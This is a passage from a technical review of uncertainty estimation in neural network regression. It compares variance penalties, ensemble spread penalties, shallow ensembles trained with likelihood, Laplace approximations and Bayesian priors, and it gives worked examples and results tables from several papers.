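| Solar flux | 0.289 | 0.118 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

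Only the solar flux has a ratio close to 0.40. For the sine, power and yacht data, the ratio and the ECE both suggest that the stated standard deviations had collapsed almost to zero. Something similar probably happened on the concrete data. The standard deviation of the score across runs was 0.51, which is what five scores near 0.1 and one near 1.3 would produce. The housing targets are standardised, so a mean squared error of 1.22 is no better than a constant prediction would be expected to give, and that network probably had a flat mean.

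The way Wong-Toi and colleagues chose the network may explain the collapse. They used the training data to find the best setting for the mean and the best setting for the standard deviation, then took the midpoint. On training data, both measures reach their lowest possible value, zero, when the mean passes through every point and every standard deviation is zero.

They compared the chosen networks with β-NLL, a loss that changes how strongly the variance affects training, and with ensembles of six unpenalised networks. The chosen networks had the lower, and so better, score for the standard deviation in most comparisons. But an accurate mean can improve this score even if the variance is not useful. On the power data, the chosen networks scored 0.034. The β-NLL networks had a mean squared error of 0.101, so they would have scored about 0.041 even with correct Gaussian standard deviations.

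The unpenalised ensembles had a much lower ECE on concrete, power and yachts, but they were unstable on most of the data sets, with mean squared errors of 155 on housing and 6.3 on yachts. The results support the map of the regions and the idea of searching along a line, but not using training data to choose a point on it. Wong-Toi and colleagues do not report rank correlation or AUSE, so it is unclear how well the predicted variances ranked the errors, even for the good networks.

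### A stronger penalty on the variance

One reason to smooth the variance more than the mean is that a single squared error is a very noisy measurement of the variance. For Gaussian noise, the natural logarithm of the squared error has a standard deviation of 2.2, or a factor of about nine. A network therefore has to average over many similar points to estimate the variance well.

The right amount of smoothing also depends on how much each function really varies. Sluijterman and colleagues derive this for two linear models, one that predicts the mean and one that predicts the logarithm of the variance. In each case, the best penalty is proportional to

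$$\frac{p}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

where p is the number of inputs and b contains the true coefficients. If the noise is the same everywhere, the coefficients for the log variance are zero and the best penalty on them is infinite, whereas the mean may still need large coefficients. There is no reason for the two penalties to be equal.

They illustrate the effect with noisy points from a parabola, where the noise grows towards both ends. They trained four networks with the same penalty on the mean and progressively weaker penalties on the variance. The network with the strongest variance penalty could not learn that the noise varied. The second learned both the mean and the variance. The third raised the variance on the right-hand side instead of learning the curve there, and the fourth, with no variance penalty, failed to learn the mean at all. A stronger penalty on the variance also solved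 the sine example.

Sluijterman and colleagues also tested a warm-up, which Nix and Weigend had recommended in 1994. During the warm-up, the variance stays constant and the network learns only the mean, so every data point has equal weight. They chose the penalties by cross-validation on each of seven data sets. Four of the results follow, with root mean square error first and log-likelihood in brackets. The log-likelihood is the negative of the NLL, so higher is better.

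| Data | Equal penalties | Separate penalties | Warm-up, equal penalties | Warm-up, separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.20 (−1.25) | 0.47 (−0.69) | 0.85 (−1.18) | 0.51 (−0.74) |
| Yacht | 8.87 (−0.60) | 3.31 (−0.48) | 1.00 (−0.25) | 0.92 (−0.22) |
| Concrete | 6.41 (−3.37) | 6.57 (−3.27) | 5.93 (−3.23) | 5.83 (−3.23) |
| Boston housing | 3.56 (−2.61) | 3.56 (−2.61) | 3.84 (−2.59) | 3.84 (−2.59) |

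Using separate penalties for the mean and the variance cut the error on the energy data by nearly four fifths, and a warm-up cut the error on the yacht data by almost nine tenths. On Boston housing neither made much difference. The best penalty on the variance was usually about as strong as the one on the mean or ten times stronger, and never weaker. For anyone who can't search for the best penalties, Sluijterman and colleagues recommend making the variance penalty ten times stronger than the mean penalty.

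The yacht results also show that a flexible variance can largely offset a bad mean in the log-likelihood. The warm-up cut the error from 8.87 to 1.00 but raised the log-likelihood by only 0.35. With a constant variance matched to each network's error, the same cut would have raised it by 2.2. Someone comparing networks by log-likelihood alone might therefore miss a ninefold difference in error.

After the warm-up, continuing to train the mean or fixing it made little consistent difference. On the concrete data, fixing the mean gave an error of 7.20 with equal penalties but 5.54 with separate ones, the best result for that data set. Neither Sluijterman and colleagues nor Wong-Toi and colleagues measured how well the variances ranked the errors.

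### When only the size collapses

Jordahn and colleagues tested whether larger predicted variances went with larger errors. They trained mean-variance networks to predict ten properties of small molecules and stopped training when the predicted mean was most accurate on held-out data. The variances were often close to zero, but for most properties, removing the molecules with the largest variances still lowered the average error of the rest. The paper reports this only as sparsification curves, without coefficients, so it's hard to tell how well the variances ranked the errors.

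One scale factor, fitted on 10,000 held-out molecules, was enough to correct the size of the predicted variances. For the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital, the rescaled NLL was −1.94, compared with −1.96 for the paper's own method, which fits the variance only on held-out molecules. A network in the interpolating region can therefore still have useful variances, and a very poor NLL before rescaling is not a good reason to discard it.

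The order did not always hold. For four other energies, the networks' variances were almost constant. For one of these, the internal energy at absolute zero, fitting the variance on held-out data improved the NLL from −2.93 to −3.46. The method freezes a network trained on squared error and adds linear variance outputs to several of its layers. The frozen network was not trained on the held-out molecules, so its errors on them are realistic.

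Jordahn and colleagues doubt that penalising the mean is the right way to deal with collapse, since very large networks can keep improving on new data after they fit every training point. That is a good argument against weakening an accurate mean to get a larger variance. But a flexible variance output needs a penalty even when it learns from held-out errors. For the same internal energy, a variance network with one hidden layer had an NLL of 5.64 with a weight decay of 0.01 and −1.72 with a weight decay of 1. An average of the linear outputs had an NLL of −3.46 with a weight decay of 0.01, and this changed very little when the decay was a hundred times weaker.

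The held-out method did not win everywhere. On Californian house prices its NLL was 0.52, against 0.43 for β-NLL.

### Penalties set automatically

Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the search by treating each layer's weight penalty as a Gaussian prior and adjusting its strength δ during training. They choose the strengths that make the training data most probable when averaged over all plausible weights. This average, the marginal likelihood, has no exact formula for a deep network. The Laplace approximation replaces the distribution of plausible weights with a Gaussian around the trained weights θ*:

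$$\log p(D\mid\delta)\approx\log p(D\mid\theta^*)+\log p(\theta^*\mid\delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma|+\tfrac{P}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Here P is the number of weights and Σ is the covariance of the Gaussian. Setting the derivative for one layer to zero, with the trained weights and the data's curvature held fixed, gives

$$\delta=\frac{k}{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}$$

where k is roughly the number of weights in the layer that the data determine. This has the same form as Sluijterman and colleagues' result for linear models, but it uses the trained weights in place of the unknown true ones. One network produces both outputs, so the penalties differ between layers and not specifically between the mean and the variance.

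Immer and colleagues also have the network output the natural parameters of a Gaussian, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), and compute the mean and variance from them. The NLL is convex in these two outputs, which can make training more stable. The experiments in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) use the same outputs for this reason.

The approximation also gives a model variance, which Immer and colleagues can add to the noise variance. These are its test log-likelihoods on five of eight data sets. Only the middle column includes the model variance.

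| Data | Mean and variance, grid search | Mean and variance, automatic | Mean and variance, automatic, with model variance | Natural parameters, grid search | Natural parameters, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.88 | −6.03 | −2.47 | −2.57 | −2.51 |
| Energy | −1.06 | −0.97 | −0.46 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Naval propulsion | 3.88 | −10.9 | 6.38 | 6.69 | 6.68 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −2.26 | −0.93 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
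| Yacht | −0.60 | −1.27 | −0.05 | −0.87 | −0.60 |

With ordinary mean and variance outputs, automatic penalties did better than a grid search on four of the eight data sets and worse on the other four, sometimes far worse. Adding the model variance made them better on all eight, probably because it kept the total variance from becoming tiny. With natural parameters, the automatic penalties again did better on four and worse on four, but never far worse. So they did about as well as a grid search, and much of the improvement in the main results came from the model variance and the choice of outputs.

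An image experiment gives clearer evidence that the penalties themselves help. The network predicted the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, and the noise in the target angles depended on the digit, with a standard deviation of 1 degree for zeros and 100 degrees for nines. Immer and colleagues knew the true distribution, so they could measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, which is zero for a perfect prediction. With natural parameters, automatic penalties lowered the divergence from 0.55 to 0.45. The error of the predicted mean barely changed, from 19.2 to 19.1 degrees, so most of the gain probably came from better variances.

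### A tuning procedure

Log-likelihood can hide a bad mean, and a collapsed variance may need only a single factor. It therefore makes sense to tune the mean first and ignore the overall size of the variance until the end. If u is the stated standard deviation, a suitable score for the variance is

$$S=\log\text{ZMS}+\overline{\log u^2}$$

A lower S is better. Apart from constants, S is twice the NLL after the best single rescaling, so multiplying every u by the same number does not change it. For a constant variance, S is the logarithm of the mean squared error, which gives a baseline. For the six example points, S is −2.34 and the baseline is −1.72, so their varying uncertainties score better than a constant one.

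1. Split the data into training, tuning and test sets. Standardise the targets and put a small floor under the variance. Sluijterman and colleagues use 0.000001.
2. Use separate networks for the mean and the variance, so that each can have its own penalty. Start with the same variance at every point.
3. Train the mean alone on squared error, and choose its penalty by the error on the tuning set.
4. Add the variance with a penalty ten times as strong as the mean's. Then try equal penalties and several stronger ones, with at least three random starts for each.
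5. Reject settings that make the mean clearly worse on the tuning set than it was after step 3.
6. Choose the remaining setting with the lowest average S on the tuning set. If it does not beat the baseline, freeze the mean and fit a simple variance output on part of the tuning set, keeping the rest to calculate S.
7. Multiply the standard deviations by √ZMS from tuning points that the variance output has not fitted. Then use the test set to compare the rank correlation with its simulated reference and to check ZMS within groups.

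For a stored volume, the tuning and test sets can both be the full volume.

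## Penalties on the spread of an ensemble

An ensemble has no variance output to penalise. Its variance comes from the disagreement between its members, so anything in the loss that changes how much they disagree is a variance penalty. Ordinary squared error already contains one. If M members predict f₁ to f_M at a point with true value y, their squared errors add up to

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-y)^2=M(\mu-y)^2+(M-1)\,s^2$$

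where μ is the average prediction and s² is the variance of the predictions, with M − 1 in the denominator.

Suppose five ensemble members predict 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, and the true value is 1.3. Their squared errors add up to 0.55. The average prediction is 1.0, with a squared error of 0.09, and the sample variance of the predictions is 0.025. The total of 0.55 is the sum of 5 × 0.09 = 0.45, from the error of the average, and 4 × 0.025 = 0.10, from the spread of the predictions.

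Training on squared error pushes the spread down at every point, and the loss gives the variance the same weight whether the average prediction is good or bad. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.16 and the error is 0.3, so a larger spread would match the error more closely but raise the loss. Five identical predictions of 1.0 would lower the loss to 0.45. The members still disagree only because they start from different random weights and training does not bring them all to the same function.

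The identity holds whether the members train together or separately. But members that share most of their weights have fewer ways to produce different predictions than separate networks, which can differ in every layer.

### Matching the pattern of the spread to the errors

The members of Xiong and colleagues' ensemble share one grid of learned features to save space. To predict the value at a point, the model interpolates the features of the surrounding grid points and passes them to five small decoders, each with two layers of 64 neurons. Most of the weights are in the grid, so extra decoders add little to the model's size. Five independent networks of the same total size would each need a much smaller grid.

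The spread of the five decoders often had a different pattern from the errors, so they added a penalty, which training computes for each batch of points:

1. At each point, compute the squared error of the average prediction and the variance of the five predictions.
2. Divide each squared error by the sum of the squared errors in the batch. This gives the point's share of the error, p.
3. Divide each variance by the sum of the variances. This gives the point's share of the variance, q.
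4. Add up p log(p/q) over the batch, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares. It is zero when they agree everywhere.
5. Multiply the divergence by a weight λ and add it to the squared errors of the five decoders.

Here is the calculation for four points, each with a variance of 1. The last column is (q − p)/s², the slope of the penalty with respect to each variance.

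| Squared error | Share of error, p | Share of variance, q | p log(p/q) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.347 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.087 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.087 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The divergence is 0.173. Raising the variance at the first point would reduce it, as would lowering the variance at the second and third.

Multiplying all four variances by 100 would leave their shares unchanged, so the divergence would still be 0.173. Variances of 400, 100, 100 and 200 give a divergence of zero, and so do variances of 0.004, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002. The penalty therefore affects the relative sizes of the variances but not their overall size. The squared-error term still pushes the spread down, so in principle the total loss is lowest when the variances are exactly proportional to the squared errors and vanishingly small. In practice,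 the penalty prevents the worst cases because its slope contains 1/s², which strongly discourages a variance close to zero at a point with a real error.

If the network cannot tell a group of points apart, the best variance under this penalty is proportional to their mean squared error, so the penalty favours the same pattern of variances as the Gaussian NLL.

Training treats the errors as constants when computing the penalty's gradient. Otherwise, the network could also reduce the mismatch by making worse predictions where the decoders disagree.

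The errors change as training proceeds, and only the late ones resemble those of the finished network. Xiong and colleagues therefore start with a weight of zero and increase it exponentially. At step t of T,

$$\lambda(t)=\lambda_{\max}\,\frac{r^{(t-1)/(T-1)}-1}{r-1}$$

with r = 500. The weight is under 1% of its maximum a quarter of the way through training, 4% halfway through and 21% after three quarters.

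### Results on five volumes

Xiong and colleagues compared six methods of estimating variance on five simulation volumes, using networks of the same size for all methods within each volume. Plume is the smallest volume, at 32 MB, and Isotropic has a billion points. Each table cell lists the PSNR in decibels, the Pearson correlation between variance and error, and the NLL.

| Method | Plume | Nyx | Supernova | Asteroid | Isotropic |
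|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 44.7 / 0.29 / 8.3 | 37.1 / 0.14 / 6.4 | 43.5 / 0.36 / −3.7 | 39.6 / 0.12 / −3.4 | 36.4 / 0.07 / 7.8 |
| Variational inference | 46.0 / 0.32 / −0.6 | 37.7 / 0.10 / 3.5 | 46.8 / 0.25 / −4.0 | 40.9 / 0.16 / −4.1 | 34.3 / 0.04 / 4.9 |
| Independent ensemble | 46.1 / 0.37 / 5.9 | 34.0 / 0.07 / −0.9 | 46.8 / 0.43 / −7.5 | 36.2 / 0.46 / −7.9 | 35.0 / 0.21 / −0.3 |
| Variance output | 42.5 / 0.54 / −5.9 | 37.3 / 0.45 / −3.1 | 46.0 / 0.54 / −6.5 | 38.4 / 0.62 / −7.5 | 37.0 / 0.49 / −3.2 |
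| Multi-decoder | 46.7 / 0.35 / 759 | 39.0 / 0.02 / 419 | 49.3 / 0.21 / 25.7 | 45.9 / 0.25 / −4.6 | 39.5 / 0.02 / 1,617 |
| Multi-decoder with penalty | 47.6 / 0.62 / −4.3 | 39.0 / 0.21 / −1.2 | 49.4 / 0.50 / −7.1 | 46.1 / 0.46 / −7.6 | 39.5 / 0.29 / −1.7 |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence that the penalty works. The penalty raised the correlation on all five volumes, by between 0.19 and 0.29. On four of them, the PSNR changed by less than 0.3 dB, so the models being compared were close to equally accurate. The penalty added only about 2% to the training time on Isotropic.

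On Plume, the penalty also appeared to improve accuracy, from 46.66 to 47.58 dB. This evidence is weaker because Xiong and colleagues trained the penalised ensemble with three maximum weights and reported the best run, judged on both accuracy and variance, while the plain ensemble had no such setting to vary. The 0.03 dB gain on Nyx could easily come from having three attempts, and even the larger gain on Plume needs repeated runs to confirm it.

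Without the penalty, the shared grid gave a lower correlation than the independent ensemble on every volume. On Asteroid, the independent ensemble matched the penalised shared grid's correlation of 0.46, but its typical error was about three times as large because each member had so little space for its grid. The penalty therefore makes up for the useful disagreement lost through sharing, and the ensemble keeps the accuracy that sharing made possible.

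The variance output had the highest correlation on every volume except Plume, but it was less accurate than the penalised ensemble on every volume, including Plume. The gap was 1.7 dB on Nyx and 7.7 dB on Asteroid. Its training may explain some of this gap. Xiong and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for it and noticed that its loss fell less steadily. They don't mention a warm-up on squared error, which greatly improved the mean in some of Sluijterman and colleagues' experiments. In Xiong and colleagues' renderings of Plume, the variance output was blurry and missed fine structure in the errors, despite its correlation of 0.54.

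Repeating the comparison on Isotropic at six compression ratios, from 20 to 10,000, gave the same order each time. The variance output ranked first on correlation and the penalised ensemble second, while the two multi-decoder ensembles had the highest PSNR.

### What the scores measure

Xiong and colleagues do not state whether they correlated the variance with the absolute or the squared error. Pearson's coefficient can differ between the two, so comparing rows within this table is safer than comparing its values with those in other papers.

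The experiments held out no data and measured errors on the full volumes. Training used 50,000 random batches of 131,072 points, so it drew each point of Plume about 780 times on average and each point of Isotropic about six times. This is the right test for a stored volume, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would help on new inputs. A large network trained on few points may have tiny training errors in places where its errors on new data are large, and the penalty would then match the spread to the wrong pattern of errors.

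Xiong and colleagues also measured how well the variance locates the worst regions, which the correlation doesn't show. They compared the 5% of points with the largest variances with the 5% with the largest errors, and counted near misses of one grid point as matches. On Isotropic, the overlap rose from 18% to 41% with the penalty. On Asteroid, it rose only from 90.8% to 91.6%, although the correlation nearly doubled, so someone looking for the worst regions of that volume would hardly notice the difference. Counting near misses raises the overlap expected by chance, by an amount that depends on how scattered the errors are, so the percentages are hard to compare between volumes.

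The unpenalised spread was far too small at some points on Isotropic. Its NLL of 1,617 implies a ZMS of roughly 3,200, whereas the target for a five-member ensemble is about 2. The decoders must have made almost identical predictions at those points, even though all of them were wrong. The penalty reduced the NLL to −1.7, probably because it raised the smallest variances.

But the spread was still the wrong size. The penalised ensemble had a worse NLL than the variance output on Isotropic and Nyx, even though its typical errors were smaller by about a quarter on Isotropic and a fifth on Nyx. Since the penalty sets no target for the size of the spread, rescaling it by √ZMS would be an easy improvement.

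### Choosing the strength and the number of decoders

Xiong and colleagues varied the maximum weight on three volumes. A stronger penalty always increased the correlation, but beyond some point it made the predictions worse than those of the plain ensemble. That point differed a great deal between volumes:

| Volume | PSNR without penalty | Highest maximum weight before accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
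| Supernova | 49.3 dB | 10 to 30 |
| Asteroid | 45.9 dB | 50 to 100 |
| Nyx | 39.0 dB | Above 500 |

More accurate networks tolerated less of the penalty. One likely reason is that the squared error shrinks as accuracy improves, while the divergence compares shares and does not shrink in the same way. The squared error at 49 dB is about a tenth of what it is at 39 dB, so the same λ gives the penalty about ten times as much weight relative to the squared error.

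They recommend a maximum weight of 5 to 10 by default, but suggest trying up to 50 for a network below 40 dB and up to 30 for one below 45 dB. These values may not work in other code, because their published formula divides the divergence by the number of points in the batch, so a weight of 10 multiplies the divergence by only 0.000076. Anyone who uses the ordinary divergence or a different batch size needs to convert the weight first.

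Increasing the weight gradually allowed a higher maximum than keeping it constant. A constant weight of 30 reduced accuracy on Asteroid, and a constant weight of 5 was already too strong on Supernova. But the growing weight averages only about 16% of its maximum over the whole of training, so a schedule that ends at 30 averages about 5. Part of its advantage over a constant weight of 30 is therefore that it applies less of the penalty. A fairer test would compare the correlations the two approaches reach at the same PSNR.

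The number of decoders mattered mainly without the penalty. On Supernova, with the total size fixed, the plain ensemble's variance tracked error increasingly well as the number of decoders rose from 3 to 15. With the penalty, extra decoders barely changed the correlation between variance and error, and at maximum penalty weights of 5 and 10 they steadily lowered the PSNR. In an ordinary ensemble, the spread of a few members is a noisy estimate, so more members help. The penalty trains the spread at each point directly, which probably reduces the need for many members. Xiong and colleagues recommend three to five decoders.

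### A test on other volumes

The penalty did much worse in *REV-INR*, where Saklani and colleagues compared a version of it with their own evidential network. Their version also had five decoders, but it used an ordinary fully connected encoder instead of the feature grid and gave each decoder a variance output. The networks took up only about 249 KB. On six volumes, the correlation between the decoders' spread and the error ranged from −0.04 to 0.15. For a dropout network of the same size without the penalty, the correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.34.

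The size of the spread was also badly wrong. On the smallest volume, the average prediction reached 77.8 dB. If the data were scaled from 0 to 1, a constant variance of the right size would have given an NLL of about −7.5, but the spread gave 0.4.

Saklani and colleagues report no results for their multi-decoder network without the penalty, so the penalty may have failed completely, or it may have improved a correlation that was even lower. Without the penalty, Xiong and colleagues had correlations of only 0.02 on two volumes. Still, the result suggests that the gains may depend on the feature grid or on details of the loss.

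Two such details could matter. *REV-INR* writes the divergence with the variance first and the error second, the reverse of the original. If the code uses this order, it weights each mismatch by the point's share of the variance. A point with half of the total error and no variance could then add as little as 0.69 to the penalty, whereas the penalty would be unlimited in the original order.

The paper's description also leaves unclear whether the squared error applies to each decoder or to their average. If it applies only to the average, the variance term in the identity at the start of this section disappears, and the decoders' predictions can differ widely without increasing the squared error, as long as their errors cancel.

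### Training the spread with the likelihood

A different approach is to put the spread directly into the loss, which is the usual Gaussian NLL. Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, train what they call a shallow ensemble, a single network with many outputs (64 in most of their tests) that share every layer except the last. The average of the outputs is the mean in the NLL, and their variance is the predictive variance.

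This loss sets a target for the size of the spread as well as its pattern. In the example with five predictions around 1.0 and a true value of 1.3, the loss is lowest when the variance is 0.09, the squared error of the average. Training would therefore push the predictions apart, from a standard deviation of 0.16 towards 0.3, whereas summed squared error would pull them together. The loss has no separate error term for each member, so the members' predictions can differ. Like any Gaussian NLL, it can still make the variance collapse where the average fits a training point exactly.

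A variance output can be trained with the same loss, so the advantage of an ensemble is that it also gives the spread of quantities computed from its predictions. Many networks for chemistry predict a contribution from each atom and add these up to get the energy of a structure. If each of 100 contributions has a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 10 when the errors are independent and 100 when they are perfectly correlated. The variances for the separate atoms are the same in both cases. With an ensemble, one adds up the contributions within each member and takes the spread of the totals. The same method works for forces, which are derivatives of the energy.

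### Comparing likelihood and squared error

Kellner and Ceriotti score variances by the relative log-likelihood:

$$\text{RLL}=\frac{\text{NLL}_{\text{constant}}-\text{NLL}}{\text{NLL}_{\text{constant}}-\text{NLL}_{\text{oracle}}}\times100\%$$

The constant baseline gives every point the same variance, equal to the mean squared error, and scores 0%. The oracle gives each point a variance equal to its own squared error and scores 100%. A negative score means that the variances are less useful than the constant baseline.

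As with the correlation, correct variances cannot reach the maximum when errors are random draws. For Gaussian errors with correct standard deviations u, the expected score on a large data set is

$$\text{RLL}=\frac{J}{J+1.27},\qquad J=\log\overline{u^2}-\overline{\log u^2}$$

If log u is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, 0.5 or 1, the result is 12%, 28% or 61% respectively. A score of 20% may therefore be close to the best possible on one data set and poor on another.

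They trained small networks on ten standard data sets. These are the scores on six of them, in per cent. All the variances were rescaled on held-out points, except in the column marked "raw".

| Data | Variance output, NLL | 64 outputs, NLL | 5 outputs, NLL | 5 separate networks, NLL | 5 separate networks, squared error, raw | 5 separate networks, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 9 | 19 | −2 | −11 | −697 | −19 |
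| Kin8nm | 15 | 14 | 13 | 13 | −283 | −27 |
| Protein | 17 | 13 | 7 | 6 | −4,120 | −52 |
| Wine | −5 | −6 | −9 | −17 | −1,776 | −33 |
| Yacht | 3 | 65 | 45 | 38 | −382 | −21 |
| Years | 21 | 24 | 24 | 23 | −2,825 | −17 |

The shallow ensemble was about as good as the variance output, except on the yacht data, where it was much better. Many of the differences are uncertain, because scores on the smaller data sets varied by 10 to 30 percentage points between random splits. Giving each member a separate network did not help. The five columns in which the predicted variance was trained or rescaled to the right size all show much higher scores than the raw squared-error ensembles, whose spread was much too small.

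Surprisingly, squared-error ensembles still scored below a constant variance after rescaling. Chance can explain much of this, so the result does not by itself show that their members disagreed in the wrong places. If the noise is the same at every point and five Gaussian members have the correct variance on average, their observed spread still varies randomly from point to point. This gives an expected score of −33% even after the best rescaling. The scores in the last column range from −52% to −17%. With 64 members, the expected score is about −1%.

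The comparison between 64 outputs trained with the NLL and five networks trained on squared error therefore exaggerates the effect of the loss. The columns with five members give a fairer comparison, and in them the NLL did better on all six data sets. Training the spread with the NLL adjusts the five predictions together at each training point, which leaves less of the spread to chance.

### Energies and forces

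Kellner and Ceriotti trained their atomistic networks with the NLL for energies and squared error for forces, and found that the forces did not need their own likelihood term. Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, reached a different conclusion after testing more kinds of material.

Their alternative to the shallow ensemble was a Laplace approximation for the last layer of a network trained on squared error. It calculates how widely the last layer's weights could vary without fitting the training data much worse, and uses the resulting variation in the predictions as the variance. The other layers stay fixed. The table gives relative log-likelihoods in per cent, after rescaling on validation data with separate factors for energies and forces.

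| Data | Energy: Laplace | Energy: NLL for energy | Energy: NLL for both | Force: NLL for energy | Force: NLL for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short peptide | −2 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 37 |
| Water | 23 | 50 | 51 | 16 | 44 |
| Barium titanate | 42 | 74 | 21 | 45 | 69 |
| Ionic liquid | −78 | 65 | 74 | −42 | 60 |
| Amorphous carbon | −16 | 32 | 21 | −9 | 5 |

For energies, the shallow ensemble trained with the NLL beat the Laplace approximation on all five data sets. For forces, the ensemble trained only on the energy likelihood was worse than a constant variance on two of the data sets. Adding the force likelihood made every force score positive and higher than before, but the energy score for barium titanate fell from 74% to 21%.

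The ionic liquid shows why rescaling was not enough. Training with the NLL for energies only gave force uncertainties that were about right for the atoms of the positive ion but much too small for the boron and fluorine atoms of the negative ion, so no single factor could correct both. Training on the force likelihood removed this difference, and the rescaling factor for the forces was then 1.0.

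The energy likelihood also raised the average force error on two data sets, from 42 to 68 meV/Å on the peptide and from 6.6 to 13.9 meV/Å on barium titanate, compared with the network trained only on squared error. On the other three data sets, the error hardly changed or fell slightly.

These scores are for structures similar to the training data. In the original split of the ionic liquid data, the validation and test structures came from different distributions, and variances rescaled on the validation set were too large on the test set. Schäfer and colleagues reshuffled the data before the main comparison.

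### Why the shared layers have to change

On the ionic liquid, the Laplace approximation gave low uncertainties to some structures with energy errors above 50 meV per atom. These structures had unusually low densities. To test whether the last layer or the rest of the network was responsible, Schäfer and colleagues drew an ensemble of last layers from the Laplace approximation and continued training with the energy NLL.

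When they updated only the last layer, the score fell from −78% to −138%. When they updated every layer, it rose to 66%, about the same as for an ensemble trained with the NLL from the start. Their explanation is that squared-error training had given the low-density structures almost the same features as ordinary ones. The last layer can't give different spreads to two inputs that have the same features.

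This result doesn't rule out every method that freezes the network. Jordahn and colleagues got useful variances from a frozen network by reading features from several of its layers, and the earlier layers may contain information missing from the last one. In Schäfer and colleagues' own tests with the force likelihood, updating the last layer alone removed the difference between elements in the ionic liquid.

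Training on the force likelihood is slow because it needs a separate derivative for every member. With 32 members, each pass through the data took about 3, 7 or 17 times as long as for a single network, depending on the architecture. Schäfer and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the energy likelihood, for which extra members add almost no computation, and then briefly training all the layers with both likelihoods. This gave nearly the same scores as using both from the start and reduced training time by up to 96%. On the peptide data set, which has the smallest structures, it saved no time with the fastest of the three architectures.

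If a network trained on squared error already exists, they recommend drawing the members' last layers from the Laplace approximation and then training the whole network in the same way.

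## Priors in Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary ensemble relies on different starting weights to keep its members apart. A Bayesian neural network has an explicit term for this in its loss, which penalises weight distributions that are much narrower or much wider than the prior. With λ = 1, the loss for variational inference is the negative of the objective that Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, call the evidence lower bound:

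$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\bigl[\log p(D\mid\theta)\bigr]+\lambda\,\text{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, D for the data, p for the prior and q for the weight distribution that the network learns. The first term measures data fit as the average NLL over weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the prior, and some practitioners change its coefficient λ.

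For a single weight with mean m and variance v, and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/k, the divergence is

$$\text{KL}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[k m^2+k v-\log(k v)-1\bigr]$$

The m² term is ordinary weight decay. The terms in v form a variance penalty, which is lowest when v equals the prior variance. The data-fit term pushes v down because varying a weight worsens the predictions at the training points.

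A linear model with one weight, y = θx plus noise of variance s², shows where the two forces balance. Setting the slope of the loss with respect to v to zero gives

$$v=\frac{1}{\dfrac{\sum x^2}{\lambda s^2}+k}$$

Suppose the squared inputs sum to 10 and s² = 1. With k = 1 and λ = 1, the variance of the weight is 0.091. A stronger prior (k = 10, λ = 1) lowers it to 0.050, while a heavier KL weight (k = 1, λ = 10) raises it to 0.50. Both changes shrink the average weight towards zero by the same amount, so "more regularisation" can either narrow the spread or widen it.

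### A variance that ignores the errors

With several inputs and λ = 1, the model variance at a point x is

$$x^\top\left(\frac{X^\top X}{s^2}+kI\right)^{-1}x$$

where each row of X is a training input. The target values do not appear. If someone replaced them all with random numbers, the fit would be terrible, but for a fixed s² the model variance would stay the same at every point. It depends on where the data lie and not on how badly the model fits them, so it can track error only if errors grow with distance from the data.

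In the one-weight example, the model variance is x²/(10 + k). Raising k from 1 to 10 lowers it from 0.091 to 0.050 at x = 1, and from 0.364 to 0.200 at x = 2. This change multiplies every variance by 0.55, so the ranking of the points by variance stays the same.

Unlike rescaling after training, a stronger prior also changes the predictions. If the true slope is 2 and noise happens not to affect the fit, the estimated slope is 1.82 with k = 1 and 1.00 with k = 10. The error at x = 1 rises from 0.18 to 1.00, while the stated standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.22. The variance is the right size on average only if the prior describes the true weights reasonably well.

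Even a correct model variance may be a poor guide to the size of the errors a user observes, because these also contain noise. In linear regression with p weights, n training points and noise variance s², the model variance averages at most ps²/n over the training inputs. For 10 weights and 1,000 points, this bound is 1% of the noise variance. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, the total variance is then nearly constant at typical points, so its highest possible correlation with the size of the observed errors is close to zero. Model variance is more useful for points far from the data and for targets with no noise.

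With several inputs, a stronger prior can also change the order. Let zⱼ be a point's coordinate along the data's j-th principal direction, and aⱼ the sum of the squared training coordinates in that direction, divided by s². The model variance is then

$$\sum_j\frac{z_j^2}{a_j+k}$$

Suppose 100 training points have typical coordinates of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, and s² is 1. Then a is 100 for the first direction and 1 for the second.

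| Point | Model variance, k = 1 | Model variance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The data determine the first weight well, so the prior barely affects it, but they constrain the second only weakly, so the prior largely determines its variance. The point (0, 1) is ten times as far out as a typical training point in its direction, and (5, 0) only five times. Under the weak prior, the more unusual point, (0, 1), is the more uncertain of the two, but the strong prior reverses this order. As k grows further, the order comes to depend only on distance from the origin, regardless of where the data are. The order therefore depends on the units of the inputs, so it makes sense to standardise the inputs before choosing a prior.

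A neural network is more complicated because it learns its features from the targets. But once those features are fixed, the same formula gives the variance from the last layer, as in Schäfer and colleagues' Laplace approximation.

### What mean-field inference loses

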